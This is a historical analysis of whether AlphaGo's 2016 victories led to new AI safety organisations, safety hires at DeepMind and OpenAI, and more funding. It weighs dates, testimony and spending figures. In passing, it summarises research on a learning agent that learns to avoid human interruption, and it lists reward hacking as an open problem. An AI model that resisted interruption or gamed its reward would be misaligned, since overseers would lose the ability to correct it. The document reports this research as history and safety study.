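Even the centre's name seems to predate the disclosure date. Kumar lists a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016, with about 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates. edX's *Spring 2016 Syllabus* (2016) for another Berkeley AI course lists its first lecture on 19 January, so classes had begun by then. Russell had presumably planned and named his own course before that date. The weekly meetings grew out of that course.

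### Russell's comments on AlphaGo

When DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, FLI's Ariel Conn asked several researchers for their reactions. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), Russell called it very impressive but found it hard to say whether it was as big an event as Kasparov's defeat, because the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan Hui. He was more struck after the first game in Seoul. In *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016), he described the core techniques of deep learning as "surprisingly powerful" and noted that AlphaGo played better than all earlier programs even when it did not look ahead at all.

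On 12 March, the day AlphaGo secured the match, he told the news agency AFP by email that faster progress than expected "makes the question of the long-term outcome more urgent". He also said that keeping powerful AI systems under human control would require "an entirely new discipline of research" (Le Roux 2016, *Rise of the Machines*).

The best evidence for a direct effect is that, less than six months before CHAI launched, its founder linked AlphaGo's success to the need for the kind of research the centre would do. He may well have pressed Open Philanthropy harder, or asked for more, because of what he had seen that week.

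But he had called for such research in 2014 and 2015, and an earlier result had already made it seem urgent. In April 2015, Quanta Magazine wrote that rapid advances had given his old concerns "heightened urgency". The example was DeepMind's program for Atari games, about which Russell said: "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed." His email was also a reply to a reporter writing about AlphaGo, so Russell might not have brought up the match unprompted.

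Ten days later he gave a cooler assessment in Conn (2016), *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, saying there was nothing "really radically new" in AlphaGo's design, although the techniques might be more powerful than researchers had thought. He had hoped that mastering Go would require a program to divide the board into parts, as people do, because AI would probably need to treat the real world in a similar way, but AlphaGo won without dividing the board.

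In his March 2015 interview, Russell had named a related ability as one of two or three things still missing for human-level AI. People plan in large steps, such as booking a flight, and leave the details until later. AlphaGo did not provide this ability, so he had less reason to move up his forecast for human-level AI than if the program had won in the way he hoped.

Russell's public speaking did not increase after the disclosure date either. Kumar lists twelve talks and panels from November 2015 to January 2016 and seven from February to June. Russell gave a lecture called "The long-term future of (artificial) intelligence" twice before the disclosure date and three times after it, though its content may have changed.

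Russell's slides for a mid-2016 colloquium on AI safety, *AI: The Story So Far*, better show the case he made when he chose his own examples. He used King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. He also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The text of the slides does not mention AlphaGo, though Russell may have brought it up while speaking.

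He used the King Midas story again at the launch, in an interview for Khan (2016), *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*. In a statement quoted in Conn (2016), *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, he said that his group's earlier work, funded by FLI, was already producing surprising ideas for safe AI systems. He did not mention Go in the interview or the statement.

Russell's later comments on AlphaGo are mostly technical. In *Stuart J. Russell*, an interview in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he describes it as a hybrid of deep learning and classical search. In *Stuart Russell*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compares how it chooses which moves to examine with his own early work on game-playing programs. In the opening chapter of *Human Compatible*, he includes AlphaGo in a short history of recent progress and notes that some experts had not expected such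 victories until 2097, if ever. He does not give AlphaGo as a reason for his concern, which he dates to 2013.

### The university and the other researchers

There is less evidence about the other people who could have responded to AlphaGo. The university had to host the centre, but Open Philanthropy did not list the university's own money among the funding sources. An administrator impressed by the Seoul match might have approved the plan more readily, without being able to pay for it.

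Selman commented on AlphaGo more enthusiastically than the other co-investigators. He told Conn in January that it was a more significant advance in AI techniques than Deep Blue, and in March that progress was "clearly accelerating". His enthusiasm may have made him keener to join. In April he and Russell were among the four co-chairs of a workshop on controlling autonomous systems. They had probably begun planning it before the Seoul match.

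The other six may have reacted similarly, and AlphaGo could have made them easier to recruit. But even if all eight researchers had wanted a centre more after the Seoul match, Russell would still have needed someone to pay for it.

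## Hiring records for safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI hired most of their early safety researchers in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Their hiring records are weak evidence that AlphaGo had an effect, because both laboratories had made commitments about safety before the match and most of the people they hired were already interested in the subject.

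Neither laboratory seems to have published when it offered these researchers jobs. Their start dates have to come from newsletters, podcasts, staff announcements and the affiliations on papers. These sources usually show the latest date a researcher could have started, and sometimes the earliest.

### Commitments made before the hires

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, about twenty months before AlphaGo's first game against Fan Hui. According to news reports at the time, Google agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. The companies did not publish its members' names, so outsiders could not easily tell what, if anything, the board did.

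The promise of an ethics board suggests that DeepMind's founders wanted safeguards well before their program beat a professional Go player, but it did not oblige DeepMind to hire any researchers.

OpenAI's founders included safety in their statement of 11 December 2015, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" and hoped OpenAI would become a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" when human-level AI came within reach. Safety had also been part of Sam Altman's June plan. These aims applied to the whole laboratory, and the founders could have pursued them without a separate safety team.

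### DeepMind

Shane Legg has no hiring date because he was one of DeepMind's three founders. He publicly supported safety research by January 2015, when he signed FLI's open letter. He later co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) with Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna, Pedro Ortega and Laurent Orseau, according to dblp, a computer science bibliography. It is unclear when Legg took on any formal responsibility for safety.

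Orseau was the first of the other four to arrive. He was an associate professor at AgroParisTech on 6 September 2013, the date of MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, and was on Google's staff by 11 January 2015. Both AlphaGo matches came later, so neither can have caused Google to hire him. In 2011 he had co-written a paper on how an agent's search for reward can go wrong, but Google may have wanted him for his more general work on the theory of AI.

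Leike and Krakovna joined DeepMind's safety team about two years later. MIRI (2016) reported their hiring in its December newsletter. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the newsletter is dated 23 December, so they had joined by then.

Jan Leike completed his doctoral thesis in 2016, according to his publication list. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* adds that the institute hired him that year and that he then moved to DeepMind, so he started there in 2016. Although a podcast episode from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), introduced him as having "recently started working at DeepMind", he had been there for at least fourteen months when it came out in March 2018.

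Victoria Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and completed a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. In FLI's *Victoria Krakovna*, a first-person profile, she says she became convinced of the importance of AI safety as a graduate student and joined DeepMind's safety team after finishing her doctorate.

The date for Ortega is the least certain. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired him, Krakovna and Leike into its AI safety group, and quoted a message that Krakovna had "just joined". The article therefore probably dates from late 2016, but Ortega could have started earlier than the other two. He had previously applied ideas from information theory and statistical mechanics to decision-making, and he later led a safety analysis team at DeepMind.

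Krakovna's message also implies that the safety group existed before she arrived. DeepMind evidently formed it without an announcement. Business Insider could not establish when, and DeepMind did not immediately respond to questions. *DeepMind's work in 2016*, the founders' review of the year (Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg, 2017), does not mention the group. It covers AlphaGo, speech, energy and health, and on safety it mentions only the Partnership on AI, a new body through which companies, non-profits and academics would develop best practices.

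### OpenAI

Dario Amodei worked at Baidu and then at Google Brain, a Google research group separate from DeepMind. He was best known for helping lead the development of a speech recognition system, according to 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017).

OpenAI's *Team update August* lists Dario Amodei among the laboratory's new staff but gives no year. The Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* described him on 30 August 2016 as someone "who now works with OpenAI", which establishes the year as 2016. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, a secondary source, dates his arrival to July and lists his role as team lead for AI safety.

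Paul Christiano arrived in two stages. Brockman, in *Team update*, first listed him as a doctoral student at Berkeley who had "written extensively about AI safety". That post has no date, but two other names on the list help to place it:

- Brockman credited Jonas Schneider with much of the engineering work on OpenAI Gym, a software toolkit that OpenAI released on 27 April 2016. The post was therefore probably written around then or later.
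- Brockman introduced Jie Tang as a new colleague. Tang was a co-author of the August update, so the earlier post must have come before it.

Christiano was an intern at this point. A later OpenAI post, *Team update*, lists him among former interns who had joined full-time. The post also mentions Universe, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2016. Timelines Wiki dates his permanent job to January 2017. Christiano therefore joined a few months after the Lee Sedol match if the internship counts as the hire, or just after the end of 2016 if only the permanent job counts.

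Other OpenAI staff contributed to safety research without having been recruited for it. John Schulman, one of its founding researchers, co-wrote a major safety paper in 2016. In *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (January 2017), Amodei credited Jack Clark, the strategy and communications director, with co-writing a post about faulty reward functions, and thanked Andrej Karpathy for help with another project.

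| Researcher | Laboratory | Start date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurent Orseau | Google, later listed at DeepMind | Between 6 September 2013 and 11 January 2015 | Before both matches |
| Paul Christiano (intern) | OpenAI | Probably between late April and August 2016 | Probably after both matches |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | By 30 August 2016, probably in July | After both matches |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | During 2016, by 23 December | Probably after both matches |
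| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | By 23 December 2016, probably that autumn | Probably after both matches |
| Pedro Ortega | DeepMind | Probably late 2016 | Probably after both matches |
| Paul Christiano (full-time) | OpenAI | Probably January 2017 | After both matches |

Start dates have the same weakness as opening dates because both come after the decision. A student may accept a job months before finishing a thesis, and a student who agreed in February to a summer internship would have decided before the Lee Sedol match in March.

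The Fan Hui result could have influenced DeepMind's hiring from October 2015 onwards, because its founders knew about it before the disclosure date.

### Safely Interruptible Agents

Papers can be evidence of safety research even where no hiring record exists. Two well-known papers came out in June 2016, about three months after the Lee Sedol match, but at least one was largely finished before the match.

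In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong studied how people can interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Orseau listed Google DeepMind as his affiliation. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was also affiliated with MIRI.

In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot earns nothing from those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though its owners care more about the boxes outside.

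Orseau and Armstrong propose temporarily overriding the robot's behaviour and having it learn as though no further interruption will happen. They proved that Q-learning, a common learning method, already works this way because it estimates the value of the best next action, whatever the robot actually does next. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the action the robot actually takes, so interruptions distort what it learns, but a simple modification fixes this.

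The dates are as follows:

| Step | Date in 2016 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for submitting the paper | 1 March | 34 days after disclosure, 8 days before the first Lee Sedol game |
| Conference accepts the paper | 6 May | 52 days after the last Lee Sedol game |
| MIRI announces the paper | 1 June | 78 days after the last game |
| Publication | 25 June | 102 days after the last game |

The deadline comes from the *Submission Instructions* of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Oxford's repository entry for *Safely interruptible agents* (2016) gives the acceptance and publication dates. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

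Orseau and Armstrong could revise the text until late May, but they needed a nearly complete argument for the reviewers by 1 March, so the Lee Sedol match cannot have prompted the research.

The work probably began in 2015, since it builds on two papers from that year, one by Armstrong and one by Nate Soares and colleagues, and contains several pages of proofs. Whether it began before or after the Fan Hui match in October is less clear. Orseau could have heard about the match from colleagues, but the two earlier papers are enough to explain why he and Armstrong took up the problem.

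### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, posted their paper on 21 June, 98 days after the last game in Seoul. The six authors came from Google (Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané), Stanford (Jacob Steinhardt), Berkeley (Christiano) and OpenAI (Schulman). They reviewed earlier research on accidents in machine learning and set out five practical problems:

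- **Side effects:** how to stop a system from doing damage on the way to its goal.
- **Reward hacking:** how to stop it from collecting its reward without doing what its designers wanted.
- **Scalable supervision:** how to train it when checking its work is too expensive to do often.
- **Safe exploration:** how to let it try new actions without causing harm.
- **Distributional shift:** how to make it behave well in conditions that differ from its training.

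It is difficult to estimate when work on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" began. Six people at four institutions wrote its 29 pages, including a survey of previous work, which probably took at least three or four months. This suggests they started in February or March, or earlier. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were also discussing the open problems of AI with Holden Karnofsky around then, so the paper may have grown out of existing conversations. But the authors could have started just after the Lee Sedol match if they worked quickly.

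Olah (2016) explained the reason for the paper the next day in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog. The risks had received a lot of public attention, but most of the discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and he and his colleagues wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. Nick Bostrom's book and FLI's open letter, which both came before the AlphaGo matches, had added to that attention, and AlphaGo may have too.

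The paper also shows that Amodei was already doing safety research at Google before he moved to OpenAI, and he had helped assess FLI's grant applications in 2015. His move therefore increased the number of safety researchers at OpenAI but not in the field as a whole.

### Three explanations for the hires of 2016

AlphaGo could have led to the hires by making people more worried about advanced AI. It could also have given DeepMind the money and reputation to recruit in every area, including safety. Or the laboratories may have been carrying out earlier intentions as suitable people became available. These explanations lead to different expectations:

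| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo raised concern | Newcomers to the subject, managers who cite the matches, and safety growing faster than other research |
| AlphaGo brought money and standing | Safety growing at about the same rate as everything else, mainly at DeepMind |
| The laboratories carried out earlier plans | Recruits with a record in the subject, contacts that predate the matches, and start dates that follow the end of a degree or another job |

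Few of the six researchers seem to have been new to AI safety. Krakovna had co-founded an AI risk organisation, Amodei and Christiano had both worked on the subject, and Orseau arrived too early to count. Leike's main field was the theory of learning machines, but he had a paper with two MIRI researchers at the same 2016 conference as Orseau and Armstrong. It would have had the same 1 March deadline, so he was working with people in the field before the Lee Sedol match. Ortega is the only one with no apparent earlier interest in safety.

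The people doing the hiring could still have become more concerned. This seems less likely at DeepMind than elsewhere, because its founders had followed AlphaGo's progress from the inside. Demis Hassabis had expected AI to beat top Go players by about 2016, so the victories should not have changed his view of the future much. In their review of 2016, the founders called AlphaGo a promising sign of AI's value and wrote that they remained "a long way" from real intelligence. But they probably would not have shared private worries on a company blog.

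The explanation based on money and standing is hard to test for DeepMind without staff figures for each field. AlphaGo made the company more famous, but it already had Google's money. DeepMind was also expanding into health and energy in the same year.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it had no victory like AlphaGo's. Its three staff updates name 37 people, including interns and short-term visitors. OpenAI linked only two of them (about 5%), Amodei and Christiano, with AI safety when it introduced them. Its safety hires were therefore a small part of general growth, and a new, well-funded laboratory could evidently attract safety researchers without winning at Go.

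AlphaGo might have helped OpenAI indirectly, by adding to the fear of DeepMind that led Elon Musk to push for higher pay in February. Timelines Wiki links that push to the Lee Sedol match, but it dates the exchange to 21 February, 17 days before the first game in Seoul. The two candidates discussed were Ian Goodfellow and Andrew Tulloch, and neither was a safety hire. Higher pay may have made it easier to recruit Amodei a few months later, but he also had his own reasons to be interested in OpenAI.

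The evidence for earlier plans is stronger. Timelines Wiki lists Amodei, Christiano and Olah among the guests at a dinner in Menlo Park in about July 2015, where Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed starting an AI laboratory. OpenAI's founders therefore knew their later safety researchers around three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, and knew about AI safety before the Seoul match.

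DeepMind also knew at least one of its recruits, Leike, before hiring him. Leike and Orseau wrote another paper for the June 2016 conference with Marcus Hutter and Tor Lattimore, and it won Leike the prize for best student paper. They would have had to submit this paper by 1 March as well. Leike came to DeepMind from the Future of Humanity Institute. By the end of 2016, researchers from the two organisations were meeting every week to discuss technical safety. The institute described this as a strengthened collaboration, which implies that they had worked together before.

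Krakovna joined DeepMind after her doctorate, Leike completed his thesis in the year he was hired, and Christiano went from doctoral student to intern to employee. Few people had suitable training in 2014 or 2015, so a laboratory that wanted a safety team might have had to wait for candidates to finish their studies.

Earlier plans therefore best explain whom the laboratories hired, but they do not fully explain how many or how quickly. DeepMind might have intended to hire one researcher, then decided on three after its success at Go. A job advertisement or staffing budget from before October 2015 would help settle this.

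### Does a hire count as a founding?

A safety team counts as an AI risk institution, even inside a company that mostly does other things. The relevant date is that of the decision to create the team, which the first few hires can help to establish. Hiring one researcher does not normally create an institution, because that person can leave or change subject, and may have joined an existing team.

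Counting the laboratories' hires would change the tally considerably. Without them, there are five cases: FLI's work in 2015, the Leverhulme Centre, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritize AI risk, and CHAI. Two of the five became public after the Lee Sedol match.

| How to count the safety hires | Cases added | Of these, after the Lee Sedol match | New total after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
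| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| One case for each team | 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 of 7 (43% or 57%) |
| One case for each person | 6 | 5 | 7 of 11 (64%) |

In the third row, the probable dates are assumed to be correct and Christiano is counted from his internship. Counting him from his permanent job would move him into 2017 and leave 6 of 10 cases (60%) after the match.

Leike, Krakovna and Ortega joined the same group at DeepMind at about the same time, so a single decision to expand may explain all three hires. Counting them separately would make AlphaGo look more important without adding any evidence that it was. It would also give that decision three times the weight of Open Philanthropy's choice of a major priority.

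Counting teams is better, but they are hard to date. A reasonable date for OpenAI's safety team is the summer of 2016, when Amodei arrived to lead it, although the founders had intended to work on safety from the start. DeepMind's team could have begun at any time from Orseau's arrival at Google, in January 2015 or earlier, to late 2016. If DeepMind had formed a safety group around him before October 2015, neither match could have caused its founding, and the 2016 hires only made it larger.

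## Testimony and later foundings that point to an AlphaGo effect

The best evidence that AlphaGo mattered comes from researchers' testimony and later foundings, rather than from the five foundings and the two laboratories' hires. Several researchers wrote in 2016 and 2017 that the program's success had changed what they expected from AI. More organisations appeared in 2017 and 2018, after their founders had a year or more to react.

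### MIRI's change of plan

The clearest statement from an organisation is in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published on 30 April 2017, thirteen months after the Lee Sedol match. Senior staff had concluded that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought. They gave four reasons: AI research was attracting more excitement and money, leading laboratories now openly aimed at AGI, the groups involved looked more profitable, and there had been "AI successes like AlphaGo".

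AlphaGo led the staff to lower their estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to rival people in other areas. They did not see it as a large conceptual advance, but they were struck that existing techniques, given enough computing power, had met so few obstacles in a game that people find so difficult.

MIRI also planned to work more closely with the main laboratories, because a short timescale left less time for new ones to appear. It would give more weight to systems resembling current machine learning. Its planned budget for 2017 was about $2.25 million, up from $1.75 million in 2016.

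This is good evidence that AlphaGo influenced an AI risk institution, but the influence was limited. MIRI had existed since 2000 and was already moving in both directions, though it now moved "more quickly and confidently". Its forecast also changed only moderately, as staff still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035.

MIRI's donors do not seem to have reacted strongly to the AlphaGo match in Seoul. According to *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, 251 people gave $589,248 to MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, about 79% of the $750,000 goal, and later gifts made up the difference. MIRI raised $2.29 million in all of 2016, up from $1.58 million in 2015. If the 2016 total includes all of Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant, donations from everyone else rose by only about 13%.

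### What people wrote in 2016

On 27 January, the disclosure date, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that advanced AI might be close, unlike Deep Blue or robotic cars. He added that he had already told people privately to treat a sudden jump in a neural network's strength at Go as a warning.

He wrote at more length during the Lee Sedol match. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, mainly used the games to illustrate arguments he had made for years:

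- **Hidden strength:** AlphaGo tried to make a win as likely as possible, even by half a point, so it had no need to build a visible lead. Professionals thought the games were close when Lee may already have been losing. Yudkowsky concluded that people facing something smarter than themselves may not know they have lost until the end.
- **Sudden progress:** AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee in five months. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person there to overpopulation.
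- **Local progress:** one company with a good idea had overtaken everyone else, as he had predicted in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

He posted this while AlphaGo was winning the third game. AlphaGo then lost the fourth, its only defeat, after some strange moves, and he added a note that the loss had partly invalidated his account. He now suspected that machines might spend longer than he had thought at a stage where they play better than people in some ways but still make mistakes that people can exploit. This was the most specific change of mind he described, and MIRI had not studied that possibility in much detail.

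The week after the match, the Future of Life Institute asked a few people in AI, economics and anthropology what it meant. Victoria Krakovna thought AlphaGo's success suggested that fewer breakthroughs might remain before general AI. By the end of the year she had joined DeepMind's safety team. This order of events fits an AlphaGo effect, although she had co-founded an AI risk organisation two years earlier and was finishing her doctorate anyway. During the match, Stuart Russell told a reporter that faster progress made the long-term question more urgent.

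Elon Musk's public reaction was friendly. On 9 March, after the first game, he tweeted "Congrats to DeepMind!" and said that many experts had thought AI was ten years away from such a result, as Teslarati reported. Hoffman's headline, *Elon Musk Says Google Deepmind's Go Victory Is a 10-Year Jump*, turned the estimate into a claim about AI as a whole. Musk may just have been repeating the figure in DeepMind's January announcement.

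Musk had been much less relaxed in private. In an email of 22 February, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he warned that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people. Three days earlier he had asked for a significant achievement within six to nine months to show that OpenAI was "for real". Both emails predate the Seoul match, and OpenAI already existed when he sent them.

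### People who were not persuaded

Alex Irpan, who writes a machine learning blog, posted his thoughts on Facebook after each game and later collected them almost unedited, so that knowing the result wouldn't change them. After the first game, Irpan (2016) called the win "amazing and historic", but saw no reason to expect AGI within a few years. His notes are useful because he recorded his opinion before AlphaGo became a landmark.

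Scepticism continued into 2017. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, told the Defense Department that there were "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI. The same MIRI (2017) newsletter summarises an argument by the data scientist Sarah Constantin that deep learning had broken the earlier trend in image and speech recognition, but not in strategy games.

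Constantin and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AlphaGo was ahead of schedule. In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom had estimated that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. AlphaGo did so two years later. But DeepMind had put far more people and computing power into the problem than earlier developers, so the early result did not necessarily mean that the rest of AI was moving faster.

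Other people had made up their minds about AI risk long before AlphaGo. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher says he began moving into AI in late 2012, when he took an online course in neural networks, largely because he worried about human extinction. Holden Karnofsky's detailed account of how he changed his mind also does not mention AlphaGo.

There seems to be no comparable testimony from a donor who began giving because of the matches. In September 2016, six months after Seoul, the article that Lifeboat Foundation reposted credited Musk and Stephen Hawking with bringing AI risk to wider attention, and did not mention Go. A year later, Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that few other funders had entered the field since Open Philanthropy announced its priority. He had thought more might,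 given the increased attention to AGI. His job left him well placed to notice if AlphaGo had alarmed many wealthy people.

### Recollections ten years later

By the tenth anniversary, the people involved were giving the Lee Sedol match a much larger role. A March 2026 retrospective (Google DeepMind, 2026) quotes Lee calling AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" and a preview of the AI era. In it, Demis Hassabis says he knew as soon as AlphaGo won in Seoul that the technology was ready for scientific problems. DeepMind went on to work on predicting the shapes of proteins.

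Hassabis therefore credits the match with prompting a decision about science, but neither he nor Lee says there that the match led anyone to found or fund an AI risk institution.

### New organisations before and after the matches

If the matches had prompted many foundings, more organisations should have appeared from 2016 onwards. This list of the better-known ones is not complete:

| Period | New organisations |
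|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | MIRI (2000), Future of Humanity Institute (2005) |
| 2011–2014 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011), CSER (2012), FLI (2014) |
| 2015 | Strategic AI Research Centre, Leverhulme Centre, OpenAI |
| 2016 | CHAI, Partnership on AI |
| 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, DeepMind Ethics & Society |
| 2018 | Centre for the Governance of AI |

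The rate of foundings rose in 2015, from less than one a year to three, and all three announcements came before the disclosure date. The rate did not clearly rise again after the matches. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which counts events in the field by year, shows a similar pattern, with hardly any events until 2012 or 2013 and a rapid increase from 2015 to 2017. The count partly reflects which events its author collected, so it is better evidence of the overall trend than of the level in any single year.

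The later organisations could still include some that AlphaGo caused.

**Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).** The researcher Andrew Critch created BERI, which incorporated in February 2017, eleven months after the Lee Sedol match. In its grant proposal, BERI (2017) said it was needed because universities can be slow to hire people and spend money, and a small non-profit could do both quickly on behalf of researchers. For example, when CHAI arranged its first conference at short notice, outside working hours, Berkeley's staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator.

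The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) records an early grant of $14,838, after Critch asked for $50,000. In July, Open Philanthropy gave BERI the $403,890 it had requested for its core staff and its work with CHAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017).

The proposal does not mention AlphaGo. The matches may have affected BERI indirectly through CHAI, its main client, but that effect would have come from Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritise AI risk, so BERI would not be a separate case of an AlphaGo effect.

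MIT and Harvard announced the **Ethics and Governance of AI Fund** in early 2017, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter*. The fund had $27 million. It only partly fits the definition of an AI risk institution because much of its subject was the effect of AI already in use.

DeepMind announced **DeepMind Ethics & Society**, a research unit, on 3 October 2017. It had about eight staff and six unpaid outside fellows, and was expected to grow to around 25 staff within a year. *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (Temperton, 2017) reported that the unit had been in development for 18 months. Counting back exactly 18 months gives 3 April 2016, nineteen days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol.

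DeepMind apparently began planning an ethics unit within weeks of the match, which fits an AlphaGo effect better than any other date among the later foundings. However, "18 months" is a round figure, so planning may have begun in February or early March, before the match.

Legassick and Harding (2017) gave more general reasons in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. They argued that technology is not value neutral and that people who build AI must take responsibility for its effects, and they cited research on racism in criminal justice algorithms. They did not mention AlphaGo, though it would have been an easy example of what DeepMind could do.

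SiliconANGLE (2017) suggested another possible motive: criticism of DeepMind that year over a project with Britain's National Health Service that broke the rules on patient records. That criticism came too late to have started the planning, but DeepMind's work in health may have raised similar questions earlier.

DeepMind's interest in ethics also predated the match. Google had promised the company an ethics board in 2014. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) reports that this separate board first met in early 2016.

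The Centre for the Governance of AI began at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. It grew out of a group at Yale University that was already forming by February 2017, so its first plans predate its founding by at least a year.

### Yearly spending on AI safety

An effect might appear in spending even if it doesn't appear in a list of organisations, because existing groups can grow. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar estimated how much organisations spent each year on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines. The last two columns of the table are projections from the growth between 2014 and 2015, which happened before the public knew of either match.

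| Year | Estimated spending | Growth on previous year | If spending had kept rising by $1.53 million a year | If spending had kept growing by 87% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | – | – | – |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 87% | – | – |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 100% | $4.81 million | $6.15 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 60% | $6.34 million | $11.52 million |

Compared with a projection that adds the same dollar amount each year, the actual figures were $1.75 million higher in 2016 and $4.16 million higher in 2017, and someone might credit AlphaGo with the difference. Compared with a projection of constant percentage growth, they were $0.41 million higher in 2016 and about $1 million lower in 2017. Both projections fit the first two years exactly, as they would any two points, so the figures cannot show which one describes what would have happened without AlphaGo.

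Data from more years before 2014 would help a little, but the field was so small then that one grant could change the trend. Yearly totals also combine the first ten weeks of 2016, before the Lee Sedol match, with the rest of the year.

The 2017 figure is a forecast from February 2017, which Farquhar called a very loose guess. It leaves out FLI's next grants and a centre planned by Yoshua Bengio. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a later summary, gives about $9 million for 2017, which would reduce that year's growth from 60% to 37%.

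Farquhar counted money when organisations spent it and included only work that people identified as AI safety. For FLI's 2015 grants, he assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Spending on technical research at universities rose from nothing in 2015 to $1.22 million in 2016. This was 37% of the total increase for the year, and it came largely from grants that FLI had awarded three months before the Fan Hui match.

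Company spending rose from $0.7 million to $1.6 million in 2016, another 27% of the increase. AlphaGo could have influenced this part, because it includes the hires at DeepMind and OpenAI. But Farquhar estimated company spending by multiplying researchers' time by $300,000 a year. When a researcher left a non-profit for a company, the estimated spending on that researcher could rise about tenfold without adding anyone to the field.

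Staff numbers would avoid that problem, but there is no matching series for 2014 to 2017. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had arrived late that year. AI Impacts also reports that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, whereas MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work in 2014. The field grew between 2014 and 2016, but two data points cannot show whether growth sped up in March 2016.

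### Could people have reacted before the matches?

Dates may understate AlphaGo's influence if people expected the result. DeepMind's Atari program was public by February 2015, and that month Hassabis told his Cambridge audience that AI would soon master Go. Facebook's researchers posted a paper on their Go program in November. They updated the paper about ten hours before DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, according to The Guardian's *No Go*.

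A founder who followed this research could have acted in 2015 on the expectation that a machine would soon beat a top player. Showing this would require a document from the time that connects Go with the decision. Even then, the cause would be DeepMind's earlier progress. The matches themselves would count only if the decision depended on them, for example if a donor had promised money on condition that AlphaGo beat a professional.

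Expectations could have had a larger effect between 27 January and 8 March 2016, when it was publicly known that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol. Just before the first game, users of the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. A funder who agreed with them might have made a decision sooner instead of waiting for the result. In that case, the possible cause would be the Fan Hui match, because its disclosure had made an AlphaGo victory seem likely.

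The case that the Seoul match influenced these foundings is also weaker because some people expected AlphaGo to win. A person who gave it a 65% chance had less to learn from its victory than someone who thought it would lose. The specialists most likely to found an AI risk institution had probably done much of their rethinking before the match.

### Could the effect have come later?

The time it takes to set up an institution is a better argument for an AlphaGo effect. The Leverhulme Centre opened 22 months after the call for proposals, and DeepMind Ethics & Society took about 18 months to plan. An organisation conceived in the week after the Lee Sedol match might therefore appear at any time from late 2016 to early 2018. All three 2017 foundings fall within that period.

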